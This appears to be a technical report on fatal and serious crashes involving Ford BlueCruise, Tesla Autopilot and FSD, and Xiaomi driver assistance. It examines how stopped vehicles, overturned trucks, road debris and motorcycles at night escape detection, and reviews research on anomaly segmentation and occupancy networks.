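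In both crashes, a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped vehicle, but neither was clearly a tight cut-out. The San Antonio witness estimated that she changed lanes 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. Even if she moved only 5 seconds before, the Ford was then about 167 metres from the Honda, on a straight, lit road. In Philadelphia, the NTSB could not establish when the car ahead, a Hyundai Genesis, left the lane, because the Ford stored only two seconds of data before the impact.

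Those two seconds are unusually informative. The distances to the Elantra below follow from the Ford's speed, and the last column gives the combined radar and camera data on the vehicle ahead:

| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle ahead, according to the Ford |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right |
| 1.8 s | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right |
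| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, already past the Elantra and in the next lane. If so, the Ford was tracking a car beyond the stopped Elantra without reporting the Elantra. After the system stopped tracking the Genesis, it reported an empty lane for about a second. At 72 mph, the Ford had to begin full braking about 1.8 seconds before impact to prevent the crash, but the system detected the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. Full braking from that moment would have cut the Ford's speed by only about 8 mph.

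A camera image saved one second before the crash shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead in the lane, with what looks like a person standing beside it. The camera reported no blockage and no threat. Even after the system registered a stationary vehicle, its confidence remained at 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and AEB required 5. The system requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second.

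This makes a missed detection much more likely than a decision not to brake for a vehicle the system had recognized. However, the record contains only the combined radar and camera result for the vehicle ahead, so the radar may have received an echo from the Elantra that the software never matched with anything in the camera image. In San Antonio the same module saved nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power.

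Neither driver was in a condition to compensate for the failure. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of the last 5 and kept looking back at the central screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone held in front of her, which the driver-monitoring camera classified as looking at the road.

### The 62 mph rule

NHTSA opened a defect inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall, in January 2025. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) states that Ford designed its cruise control "to inhibit any response to reported stationary objects" when the car approaches at 62 mph or more, because of the risk of false detections at long distances. The NTSB gives the threshold as 65 mph and reports that Ford was also concerned about sudden braking in front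 of other traffic. Both Fords were traveling faster than 70 mph, above either threshold.

This rule dates from the first radar cruise controls and is still in use on a car with a camera and five radars. The owner's manual did not mention the speed threshold, although the ISO standard has always called for carmakers to disclose such a limit. Hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph drivers could take their hands off the wheel while the cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle that had been stationary all along.

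Above that threshold, only AEB was left to brake for a stationary vehicle. It nominally worked up to the car's top speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current radar-camera systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at such speeds in the dark. Drivers could also switch AEB off and continue to use BlueCruise.

Removing the speed threshold would probably not have been enough in Philadelphia. If the combined data did not show a stopped car until 0.4 seconds before impact, the cruise control had nothing to respond to before then either. Ford adopted the threshold because it did not trust its sensors to identify stationary objects far ahead, and the late detection in Philadelphia suggests that this distrust was justified.

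Besides the two fatal crashes, NHTSA identified four more collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects in the lane, among 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving Ford vehicles. Two of the four involved Ford's simpler, hands-on lane-centring system. Many owners also said they had to brake hard because the cruise control had not slowed for a vehicle ahead. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody counted the times the system worked. NHTSA concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors".

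NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (June 2025) asks Ford how closing speed, ambient light, lit tail lights and flashing hazard lights each affect the system, and requires the engineering justification for any speed threshold. Answers backed by test data would be more useful than further crash reports, because a high-speed crash into a stopped vehicle at night involves all these factors at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

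The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that both crashes were likely beyond the capabilities of the Fords' collision avoidance systems. It listed the drivers' failure to respond first among the causes of both crashes. The contributing factors it listed included the system's inability to detect the stopped Honda in San Antonio, and the car's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control with BlueCruise in Philadelphia. The board found that at 45 mph, the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or make the crash less severe. A car traveling at that speed can stop in time if full braking starts at least 1.1 seconds before it would otherwise hit.

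The board asked Ford to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that tie the maximum speed of such systems to what they can detect. To follow them, carmakers would have to either lower the systems' maximum speed or improve their sensors. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, the board also found that the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the two crashes. Ford told Reuters reporter Shepardson that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", and noted that one of its drivers had been impaired by alcohol. NHTSA's investigations were still open then.

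## Overturned trucks and road debris (2020 onward)

Unlike the stopped cars in the previous section, an overturned truck has its roof or underside facing approaching traffic, and a ladder or loose tyre doesn't look like a vehicle from any angle. Radar-based cruise control tends to discard echoes from these objects because they are stationary, and the camera has to recognize a shape that its training images may never have contained.

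Road debris is a fairly common hazard. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that it played a part in more than 200,000 police-reported US crashes from 2011 to 2014, in which about 500 people died.

### Taiwan and Fontana

At 6:35 a.m. on 1 June 2020, a delivery truck overturned on National Highway 1 in Taiwan, and within minutes a Tesla Model 3 drove into its roof. Traffic-camera footage shows the Tesla approaching in the fast lane while another vehicle slows and drives around the truck, according to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020). Gizmodo Australia (2020) reported clear weather, broad daylight and only one apparent attempt to brake, just before impact. AI Incident Database's *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020) reports that the Tesla barely missed a pedestrian. Neither driver was hurt.

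The evidence that Autopilot was on is the driver's statement to police, reported in Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*. According to the article, he said he was driving at about 110 km/h and braked as soon as he saw the truck. He also reportedly said that Full Self-Driving was off. He had a reason to blame the car after hitting the truck, and the footage can't show whether he or the car braked.

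Steven Hendrickson died after his Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned Mack truck on the 210 Freeway near Fontana, California, at about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021. The truck had overturned five minutes earlier and blocked two lanes, according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021) adds that the car also hit the truck driver and a motorist who had stopped to help, and that both had major injuries.

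The California Highway Patrol first announced that Autopilot "was engaged", then said within a day that it had made no final determination, as MarketBeat and Claims Journal's *Tesla Crash Victim Lauded ‘Full Self-Driving’ in Videos on Tiktok* (2021) both reported. Hendrickson had posted videos of himself in the car with his hands off the wheel, which show a habit but don't establish what happened that night.

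Tesla later provided better evidence. A Wall Street Journal video, which VoiceTube reposts with a transcript, reports Tesla's position that the car warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and began braking before impact. Tesla's cars give those warnings while Autosteer is on, so this account implies that he used Autopilot on that drive. It doesn't show which mode the car was in during the last seconds, or how early it began braking.

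An expert in the same video thought that Tesla had probably not trained the system on pictures of an overturned double trailer. He said the truck had lights, but in unusual positions. A person would have seen that something big was in the road without knowing what it was.

### How an object ends up with no label

An object detector can only identify objects that belong to a fixed list of classes. To train one, people draw and label boxes around every object on the list in a large set of images. Training then adjusts the network until its scores for the right class are high inside those boxes and low everywhere else. In use, the network gives each candidate box a separate score for every class, and the software drops any box whose best score is below a threshold.

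The scores below are invented, with a threshold of 0.5. They need not add up to 1, because many detectors score each class separately.

| Object in the lane | Car | Truck | Pedestrian | Motorcycle | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck from behind | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Box labelled "truck" |
| Roof of an overturned truck | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |
| Ladder | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | None |
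| Loose tyre | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.21 | None |

The roof scores poorly because it is a plain rectangle without the wheels, lights and bumper that mark the back of a truck. The tyre gets a low score as part of a motorcycle. If a system relies only on these boxes, its planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, receives no box for the last three rows and treats the lane as empty.

Training can make this worse. Suppose a few training images contain a tyre in the road, but nobody drew a box around it because tyres aren't on the list of classes. The network then learns to give that patch a low score for every class, as it does for bare asphalt.

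Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would make the detector report the truck's roof, along with every billboard and shadow that scores at least 0.3. Reporting the ladder would require a threshold below 0.08, which would make the detector useless. Engineers can also add classes, and "ladder" and "tyre" are easy to add, but trucks also drop mattresses, sofas and sheets of plywood. A list of common items would still leave out the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together occur regularly.

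### Xiaomi's barrier

Recognizing an obstacle doesn't always prevent a crash. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui, China, with the company's Navigate on Autopilot engaged. Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead, and barriers diverted traffic into a lane on the opposite side. The car hit a barrier, and the three students inside the car died.

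Xiaomi published a log, which Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance switched on |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Reminder to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead, car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left, brake pedal at 31 percent |
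| 22:44:26 | Driver steers slightly right, brake pedal at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Impact at about 97 km/h |

The driver therefore had two to four seconds, and spent part of that time understanding the warning. The car lost only 19 km/h in that time, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 metres per second squared. A car braking at 9 metres per second squared, the full braking assumed in earlier sections, needs 58 metres to stop from 116 km/h. If the SU7 slowed steadily, it travelled between 59 and 118 metres from the warning to the crash. Full braking from the moment of the warning could therefore have prevented the crash, but with only about a metre to spare if the driver had two seconds.

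AEB did not act. Xiaomi said that the obstacle was a water barrier, a hollow plastic block that road crews fill with water, and that its AEB did not support that type of object, according to Gizmochina (2025). Zhu and the AFP report in Space Daily (2025) describe a concrete barrier. Whatever the barrier was made of, one function in the car had detected it and begun to slow down, but AEB, which could brake hardest, was limited to a list of object types that did not include it. A short list is a simple way to avoid false alarms, since it keeps the car from braking hard for cones and plastic barriers that line the lane.

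All of this comes from Xiaomi's own data. The car's owner, whose fiancée died in the crash, told a Chinese newspaper that he was sceptical of the company's statement. Fortune (2025) reported that police were investigating. China has since moved to tighten its rules for driver assistance.

Data from such sites is only now becoming available to researchers. *WorkIng* (2026) is a dataset from a motorway work zone where a full closure forces traffic onto the other carriageway, much like the site in Anhui. It has about 69,000 labels for work-zone equipment and includes recordings from lidar and six cameras. Of the 32 kilometres recorded, 12.7 were driven at night. But all the recordings come from one construction corridor 6 to 7 kilometres long, so a detector trained on them would be shown the same barriers thousands of times and very few other kinds.

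### Tests with objects that are not on the list

Researchers have measured the problem since at least 2016, when the Lost and Found dataset appeared. It has 13 street scenes with 37 types of obstacle on the road, according to *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025). SegmentMeIfYouCan, released in 2021, has two sets of test images. One has 100 images of varied unusual objects, and the other has 327 images of small obstacles on the road, some taken at night or in bad weather.

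CODA (2022) tested object detectors on 1,500 real scenes with unusual objects. Detectors trained on standard driving data found few of these objects. Their average recall, which measures how many objects a detector finds and how well its boxes fit, was at most 12.8 percent. CODA's seven main categories include vehicles, people, animals, traffic facilities and obstructions, according to *AD-EE* (2025).

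Most of the recent work uses segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The usual starting point is Cityscapes, a set of street images with 19 classes. The simplest way to find an unknown object is to look for pixels where the network is unsure:

anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability

If the network gives a pixel a 97 percent probability of being road, the pixel's score is 0.03. If it divides a truck's roof between wall (40 percent), truck (30 percent) and other classes, the score is 0.6 and the roof stands out. The method fails when the network gives a wrong class a high probability, such as 97 percent road for a grey ladder on grey asphalt.

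Two metrics are common. Average precision (AP) runs from 0 to 100 and rewards methods that rank unknown pixels above normal ones. The other, FPR95, is the share of normal pixels that a method flags wrongly when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the unknown ones. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compare their own method with earlier ones on SegmentMeIfYouCan, among them PEBAL, RbA, UNO and OoDDINO:

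| Method | Varied objects: AP | Varied objects: FPR95 | Small obstacles: AP | Small obstacles: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 | 40.8% | 5.0 | 12.7% |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9 | 11.6% | 91.8 | 0.5% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0% | 93.2 | 0.2% |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 | 7.7% | 94.5 | 0.05% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5% | 90.6 | 0.07% |

The jump in scores between 2022 and 2023 is real progress, largely from networks that classify whole regions instead of single pixels. Since then, scores have mostly changed by a few points, which may not mean much because published results for the same method can differ by more than that. On RoadAnomaly, an older test with only 60 images, Mu and colleagues report an AP of 87.1 for OoDDINO, while *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports 95.2.

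Both metrics also count pixels rather than objects, so a method can score well while missing many small objects. Suppose a test contains one sofa that fills 100,000 pixels and 20 distant tyres of 200 pixels each. A method that finds the sofa but misses every tyre still finds 96 percent of the unknown pixels.

For the same reason, false alarms look rarer than they are. If a million pixels of an image show road, an error rate of 0.07 percent means 700 misclassified pixels. If those were all in one place, they would form a patch about 26 pixels square, which is about the size of a real obstacle in the distance.

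No method does well on every benchmark. On the part of Lost and Found used in the Fishyscapes benchmark, LARAD reaches an AP of 77.8, against 93.6 for PixOOD, another 2026 method. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on an object's surroundings, which makes it less sensitive to very small objects. PixOOD scores only 68.9 on the varied objects of SegmentMeIfYouCan. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 93.1 on Lost and Found, compared with 40.3 for the simple formula above.

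The truck in Taiwan would also not count as unknown in these tests, because they define an unknown object as one outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, which include "truck". *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that Fishyscapes removes images in which the unusual object is a bicycle or a child. The benchmarks therefore measure how well a network finds debris, but provide little evidence of how it handles familiar objects in unfamiliar positions.

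LARAD partly fixes this. Its training set, Logic-6K, has more than 6,000 images in which software has moved ordinary background objects onto the road. A network that detects only strange textures will not distinguish a traffic cone in the lane, which is a hazard, from a harmless one at the roadside.

### Asking in words

Since about 2021, networks such as OpenAI's CLIP have learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP can compare a picture with any phrase, so in principle a detector could look for a "mattress" without training on labelled images of mattresses.

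Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use CLIP to check for obstacles on the road. Their software outlines the whole road area and finds patches inside the outline that the network did not recognize as road. It cuts out each patch and uses CLIP to compare it with the 19 known classes. If CLIP is more than 80 percent confident of a match, the software marks the patch as normal. Otherwise, the patch counts as an obstacle. The method needs no extra training.

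The software might still miss an overturned truck. If CLIP recognizes the patch as a truck, the software marks the patch as normal because the ordinary network is supposed to detect trucks, but that network may have missed this one.

*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) lets users add an object to the vocabulary while the system is running, without retraining. Its stated weakness is the accuracy of the CLIP-based maps that mark unknown regions. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) uses text prompts to find objects in 3D and needs no hand-labelled boxes for training.

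Nobody can name in advance every object a car will encounter, though. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) makes this point in a comparison of seven detectors that estimate 3D positions from a single camera and accept arbitrary class names. Their main weakness was vocabulary. They were better at estimating where objects were, and their results changed with the wording of the prompt. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) uses CODA-LM, a set of questions and answers about CODA-style scenes that includes debris. The questions point to the object, so a good score shows that a model can describe debris when given its location.

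If finding an object is easier than naming it, a car that only needs to avoid the object could skip the name.

### Predicting which space is occupied

Occupancy networks divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predict whether each one is occupied. An overturned truck then appears as a large block of occupied voxels across the lane, whether or not the software can classify it.

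A camera-based occupancy network first extracts visual features from every image. It uses each camera's position and direction to calculate where each voxel would appear in each image. It then collects the features at those locations, usually combines them with features from earlier moments, and estimates the probability that the voxel is occupied. Many versions also predict a class, but a voxel can still be marked as occupied when its class score is low. Tesla presented a network of this kind in 2022.

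The method depends on the cameras placing objects consistently. If one camera's actual direction differs by half a degree from the one the software uses, an object 100 metres away shifts by 0.9 metres, or about two voxels of a typical size. John Bernal, who used to label images for Tesla, says in the Wall Street Journal video that he often saw such errors, where an object could be on the ground in one camera's view and several feet away in another's. Tesla fired Bernal in 2022, so he isn't a neutral witness. But the newspaper also obtained raw data from another 2021 crash near Los Angeles, in which one camera detected a crashed pickup and another did not, and the Tesla hit it at full speed.

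Training the network requires labels showing which voxels, or cubes of space, were occupied, and nobody can label millions of them by hand. Research datasets usually derive the labels from lidar. Software lines up many scans from the same drive and marks a voxel as occupied if laser points landed in it, or as free if beams passed through it. Voxels that no beam reached are marked unknown, and training typically ignores them. Moving vehicles would smear across the combined scans, so the software aligns their points separately, using labelled boxes.

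Combining scans matters most for small objects. The lidar in *WorkIng* has 128 beams spread over 40 degrees vertically. If they were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be 55 centimetres apart at a distance of 100 metres. A tyre lying flat, about 20 centimetres high, would then be hit in roughly one scan out of three. Once the recording car is 10 metres away, a scan shows the tyre clearly. Labelling happens afterwards, so software can use that scan to mark the tyre in earlier images. Tesla's customer cars have no lidar, so labels from their recordings have to come from 3D reconstructions of the video.

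### Where small and distant objects still disappear

The nuScenes version of Occ3D, a widely used research benchmark from 2023, has a coarse grid of 640,000 voxels, each 40 centimetres wide. The grid extends 40 metres in each direction. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, so software limited to this grid could not prevent a motorway crash into a stationary object.

A bigger, finer grid requires much more computation. Extending it to 160 metres in each direction, with 10-centimetre voxels, would need about 655 million voxels, a thousand times as many. Developers can limit small voxels to areas near the road surface or the car's path, but then they need a method for choosing where finer detail is needed.

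The tyre lying flat on the road is a problem even at short range. It is only half as high as a voxel in Occ3D, so it shares its voxels with the road surface, which also counts as occupied. To react to the tyre, the network must distinguish "road" from "something on the road", which brings back a little of the classification that occupancy was supposed to avoid. The tyre also fills perhaps four of the 640,000 voxels, so missing it barely raises the training loss or lowers the test score, unless engineers give such objects extra weight.

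Farther away, the camera captures less detail. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 50 degrees, a tyre at 100 metres is about 14 pixels wide and 4 high. Training labels are also scarce at that distance. *TruckDrive* (2026), a motorway dataset, reports that in earlier, mostly urban datasets the number of labelled objects drops sharply after 80 metres, and that labels beyond 100 to 200 metres are rare. *TruckDrive* is helping to close this gap in labels, with lidar reaching 400 metres and about 165,000 frames labelled by hand.

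The task is still hard with lidar in the car. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) is a lidar dataset with unexpected objects on the road, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. Two standard ways of measuring a network's uncertainty reached an average precision (AP) of only 6.9 and 0.2 on it, according to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). These scores can't be compared directly with those from the camera tests because the scenes differ, but they show that software can miss unexpected objects even when it has accurate distances.

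Occupancy prediction also still depends on the training data, in which cars, walls, trees and kerbs fill most of the occupied space. A truck's roof is enough like a wall that the network may well mark its space as occupied. A thin ladder is harder because it is less like those common objects. Carmakers who want more ladders in the data have to find them, for example in recordings from customers' cars.

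Even a perfect grid leaves the decision to brake, because a plastic bag and a concrete block can fill the same voxels.

### Debris under Full Self-Driving

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out from San Diego in a Model Y to film a drive to Florida on FSD. About 60 miles in, the car ran over a large piece of metal in its lane and damaged its suspension. Electrek reported that in the video, the passenger notices the object well before the car reaches it, but the car does not avoid it. The driver also had time to intervene.

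The two men wanted to show that the system worked, so they probably didn't stage a failure. The incident happened three years after Tesla presented its occupancy network. Tesla has since moved FSD towards end-to-end software, which need not produce an explicit occupancy grid. The video can't show whether the car failed to detect the metal or detected it and classified it as harmless.

One collision with debris isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because drivers rarely post videos of a car steering around a tyre. A few weeks later, Tesla's release notes for FSD version 14 listed better steering around tyres, branches and boxes, but Tesla did not say how often the car had hit them before.

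## Motorcyclists struck from behind at night (2022 onward)

In July 2022, two Teslas drove into motorcycles within 17 days, both in the dark on freeways in the American West, and both riders died. A motorcycle on a freeway should be one of the easier hazards for driver assistance, because radar can pick out a moving vehicle by its Doppler shift and object detectors built for driving normally include "motorcycle" as a class. Neither the filtering of stationary echoes nor a missing label therefore explains why a car would hit one.

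NHTSA suspected that Autopilot was on in both cars and sent investigators. AP's *US agency probes Tesla crashes that killed 2 motorcyclists* (2022) described a potential new hazard in which partly automated cars "may not stop for motorcycles". News reports have grouped two later deaths with these, one in Florida that August and one near Seattle in April 2024. Details now public show that those two were different kinds of crash.

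### What is known about each crash

| | Riverside, California | Draper, Utah | Boca Raton, Florida | Snohomish County, Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 7 July 2022, 4:47 a.m. | 24 July 2022, 1:09 a.m. | 26 August 2022, 2:11 a.m. | 19 April 2024, 3:42 p.m. |
| Road | State Route 91, carpool lane | Interstate 15, carpool lane | SW 18th Street, before a traffic light | State Route 522, rush-hour queue |
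| Car | 2021 Model Y | 2020 Model 3 | Model 3 | 2022 Model S |
| Motorcycle | Yamaha V-Star | Harley-Davidson | Kawasaki Vulcan S | Yamaha YZF-R6 |
| System in use | Autopilot suspected | Autopilot, according to the driver | Autopilot, according to data reported to NHTSA | FSD, according to the car's data |

The evidence is weakest for the Riverside crash. A month afterward, a California Highway Patrol spokesman told AP that officers were still investigating whether Autopilot had been on.

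*Tesla Autopilot Kills Motorcyclist, Sparks Investigation* (Kotoski, 2022) reports that the driver in the Draper crash told police he had Autopilot on and did not see the motorcyclist. The parents of the rider, 34-year-old Landon Embry, sued Tesla and the driver in 2024. Their complaint, as summarized in Jin's *Tesla sued by family of motorcyclist killed in Utah autopilot crash*, alleges that the car was traveling at 75 to 80 mph, that the driver was "tired", and that the cameras should have identified the motorcycle. Of the crashes in the public record, Draper comes closest to a clear case of a car on Autopilot failing to react to a motorcycle at night.

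Both crashes happened in carpool lanes, perhaps only because motorcyclists and Autopilot users both like them. Federal law lets solo motorcyclists use these lanes unless a state obtains an exception, as RevZilla's *Federal officials investigating two recent crashes involving Teslas that killed motorcyclists* (2022) explained. The Culver City driver preferred them for Autopilot because the traffic ahead rarely changes lanes.

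The Boca Raton crash looked similar at first, because KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported in October 2022 that federal data showed Autopilot was engaged. Boca Post's *Boca Raton Lawyer Facing Charges For Last Year's Deadly DUI Crash* (2023) later gave the investigators' account. The rider, Ingrid Noon, was slowing for a yellow light when the Tesla came up behind her at 104 mph, and its computer recorded 100 percent acceleration. The driver's blood alcohol was 0.211 percent, more than twice the usual US limit.

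Given that speed and acceleration, the driver was almost certainly pressing the accelerator, which overrides both the cruise control's set speed and emergency braking. Stopping from 104 mph would have taken 120 metres at full braking. The driver pleaded guilty to vehicular homicide in December 2024, and prosecutors dropped the drunk-driving manslaughter charge. The Florida Bar's *Notice of Determination or Judgment of Guilt* (2024) lists a scheduled sentence of 24 months in prison and seven years of probation.

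### The crash near Seattle

The fourth crash happened on a sunny afternoon, in traffic moving at about 4 to 6 mph. The driver told police he had been using "autopilot" and looking at his phone. Three months later, ABC News' *Tesla in Seattle-area crash that killed motorcyclist was using self-driving system* reported that the event recorder showed Full Self-Driving in use. NHTSA then began gathering information on the crash too.

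The Washington State Patrol obtained Tesla's records under a search warrant. According to Rhue's *Case Summary*, the driver switched on FSD at 3:40 p.m. At 3:41 the car sounded a warning because it detected no hands on the wheel. At 3:42 the driver pressed the accelerator, overriding the speed the car had chosen, and the car warned him again. It then detected a potential collision and began emergency braking. The driver pressed the accelerator again, which cancelled the braking, and the car ran over Jeffrey Nissen, who had stopped with the traffic. The accelerator stayed at 95 to 100 percent for ten seconds after the impact.

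The driver may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The software had started to brake for the motorcycle, so this crash is better evidence of a problem with driver supervision than of a failure to detect motorcycles. MPR News' *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser who reviewed the documents for NPR, as saying that "the lack of driver engagement is directly responsible".

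In January 2026 Nissen's family sued Tesla for selling what they call "unreasonably dangerous" technology. At the time, prosecutors were still reviewing the case and had not charged the driver, according to Gaitán in *Family of WA man killed by Tesla driver using Autopilot sues company*.

The evidence for a pattern of cars failing to detect motorcycles in the dark and hitting them therefore comes mainly from the Riverside and Draper crashes. Krisher (2022), in *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths*, counted four fatal motorcycle crashes in the federal data for mid-May to September 2022, two of them in Florida, so there is at least one more case from that summer. Krisher added that the data did not establish whether the technology or the drivers were at fault.

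### Tail lights that look like a distant car

One popular explanation is that the cameras misidentified the motorcycles as distant cars. Some motorcycles, particularly cruisers such as Harley-Davidsons, have two rear lights set low and fairly close together. In the dark, a camera may detect little else, and these lights can look like those of a car far away. A commenter under a forum post titled *Self-Driving Teslas Are Fatally Striking Motorcyclists More Than Any Other Brand* gave this explanation from memory, adding that the Tesla would then treat accelerating as safe.

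The geometry works, at least for a single image. A camera can estimate the distance to an object if the software knows the object's real width:

distance = focal length × real width / image width

The camera in the previous section's example, with an image 1,920 pixels wide covering 50 degrees, has a focal length of about 2,060 pixels. Two lights 0.3 metres apart on a motorcycle 40 metres ahead are then about 15 pixels apart in the image. If the software treats them as the lights of a car, 1.5 metres apart, it calculates a distance of 200 metres. This is five times the real distance because the assumed width is five times the real width. A cruise control using that result would treat the motorcycle as too far away to slow down for.

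But the lights' height in the image should reveal the error. Suppose the camera is 1.3 metres above a flat road. A motorcycle's light 0.7 metres above the road and 40 metres away appears 31 pixels below the horizon. A car's lights, 0.9 metres high and 200 metres away, appear only 4 pixels below it. Low lights therefore make a motorcycle look nearer, whereas the theory needs it to look farther away. The two heights in the image would match only if the software misjudged the camera's tilt by about three quarters of a degree or the road dropped by 2.6 metres over those 200 metres, and both are possible on a real road.

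A stronger objection is that the software can calculate time to collision without knowing the object's size. Call the focal length f, the real width W, the distance Z and the closing speed v. The image width is f × W / Z, and as the gap shrinks it grows at a rate of f × W × v / Z². Dividing the first by the second gives:

image width / growth rate = Z / v

The real width cancels out, leaving the time to collision. If two lights are 15 pixels apart and the gap is widening by a quarter every second, impact is four seconds away, whether the lights belong to a motorcycle or a car.

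The mistaken reading also implies an implausible speed. If the distance is five times too large, so is the closing speed. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second closes on the motorcycle at 10. The software would calculate a closing speed of 50, which would mean that a car with its tail lights showing is reversing towards it at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a freeway. A tracker with any sensible limits on how vehicles move should reject that.

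Growth is hard to measure at a distance, though. These are the numbers for the same lights at a closing speed of 10 metres per second:

| Distance | Spacing in the image | Growth over the next half second | Braking needed after that half second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 6 pixels | 0.3 pixels | 0.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 15 pixels | 2 pixels | 1.4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 31 pixels | 10 pixels | 3.3 m/s² |

At 100 metres, glare around the lights could easily hide a change of a third of a pixel. At 20 metres the change is unmistakable, and because the motorcycle is still moving, the car only has to slow by 10 metres per second. That requires braking at 3.3 metres per second squared, just within the ISO limit for cruise control. The size illusion could therefore delay the reaction, but software that also measured growth would still brake in time.

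A given car's software may not measure growth. A neural network that estimates distance learns whichever cues worked in its training data. If nearly all pairs of red lights in that data belonged to cars, their spacing would have been an excellent cue, and the network might rely on it too heavily. The theory could therefore still be right as a description of a training problem. After the Seattle crash, Sam Abuelsamid, the analyst quoted earlier on emergency braking, said more generally that Tesla's camera-only system could measure an object's distance wrongly. Bongshomoy's *মার্কিন যুক্তরাষ্ট্রে টেসলা যে মোটরসাইকেল চালককে হত্যা করেছিল*, a Bengali article, relays his comment from Reuters.

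The tail-light explanation is plausible, but no investigator appears to have confirmed it in any crash. Testing it would require the camera images and the software's distance estimates from the Riverside or Draper crash, along with a description of which lights were lit. Many motorcycles have a single tail light, so there is no spacing between lights for the software to misjudge. The investigators' account of the Boca Raton crash mentions only one brake light, and the Seattle crash happened in daylight.

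### The competing explanations

A motorcycle is a small target even when the software can recognise it. If a rider is 0.8 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres, the motorcycle has to be less than half as far away to fill the same width in the image. A detector that needs 25 pixels of width would find the car at about 150 metres and the motorcycle at about 66. David Kidd, a researcher at IIHS, said in the institute's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) that narrow targets are harder for both camera- and radar-based systems, "especially at higher speeds".

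But small size alone is a weak explanation for a freeway crash. Nobody has published the Draper rider's speed, but if he was riding at 65 mph and the Tesla was doing 77, the car took almost 19 seconds to close the last 100 metres. Even a detector that needed the motorcycle to be within 50 metres would have had nine seconds. With that much time, a cautious braking threshold can't explain the crash either. The software would have had to miss or misjudge the motorcycle for a long time. If the rider was much slower, late detection becomes a more likely explanation, as it was for the two Fords.

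A weak radar echo is an even less convincing explanation for these crashes. The power of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a motorcycle that reflects a tenth as much as a car is detectable at 56 percent of the car's range, or 112 metres for a radar that detects a car at 200 metres. If it reflects a hundredth as much, the range is still 63 metres. These ratios are assumptions, but a motorcycle would have to reflect far less than this for the weak echo to matter at a modest closing speed.

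The radar may not have been in use. AP reported that safety advocates thought Tesla's switch to cameras alone hurt its systems in the dark. The 2020 Model 3 in the Draper crash was presumably built with radar, but it is unclear whether the car's software still used it. A working radar would have supplied the distance and closing speed, which the camera got wrong according to the tail-light theory.

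Riders often keep to one side of the lane, which leaves less room for error in path prediction. A car 1.8 metres wide will hit a car of the same width ahead of it unless their centres are at least 1.8 metres apart sideways. If the car is centred in the lane and a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide is one metre to the left of centre, they overlap by only 30 centimetres. Software that places the motorcycle 30 centimetres too far left, an ordinary error on a gentle curve, will predict a clean pass.

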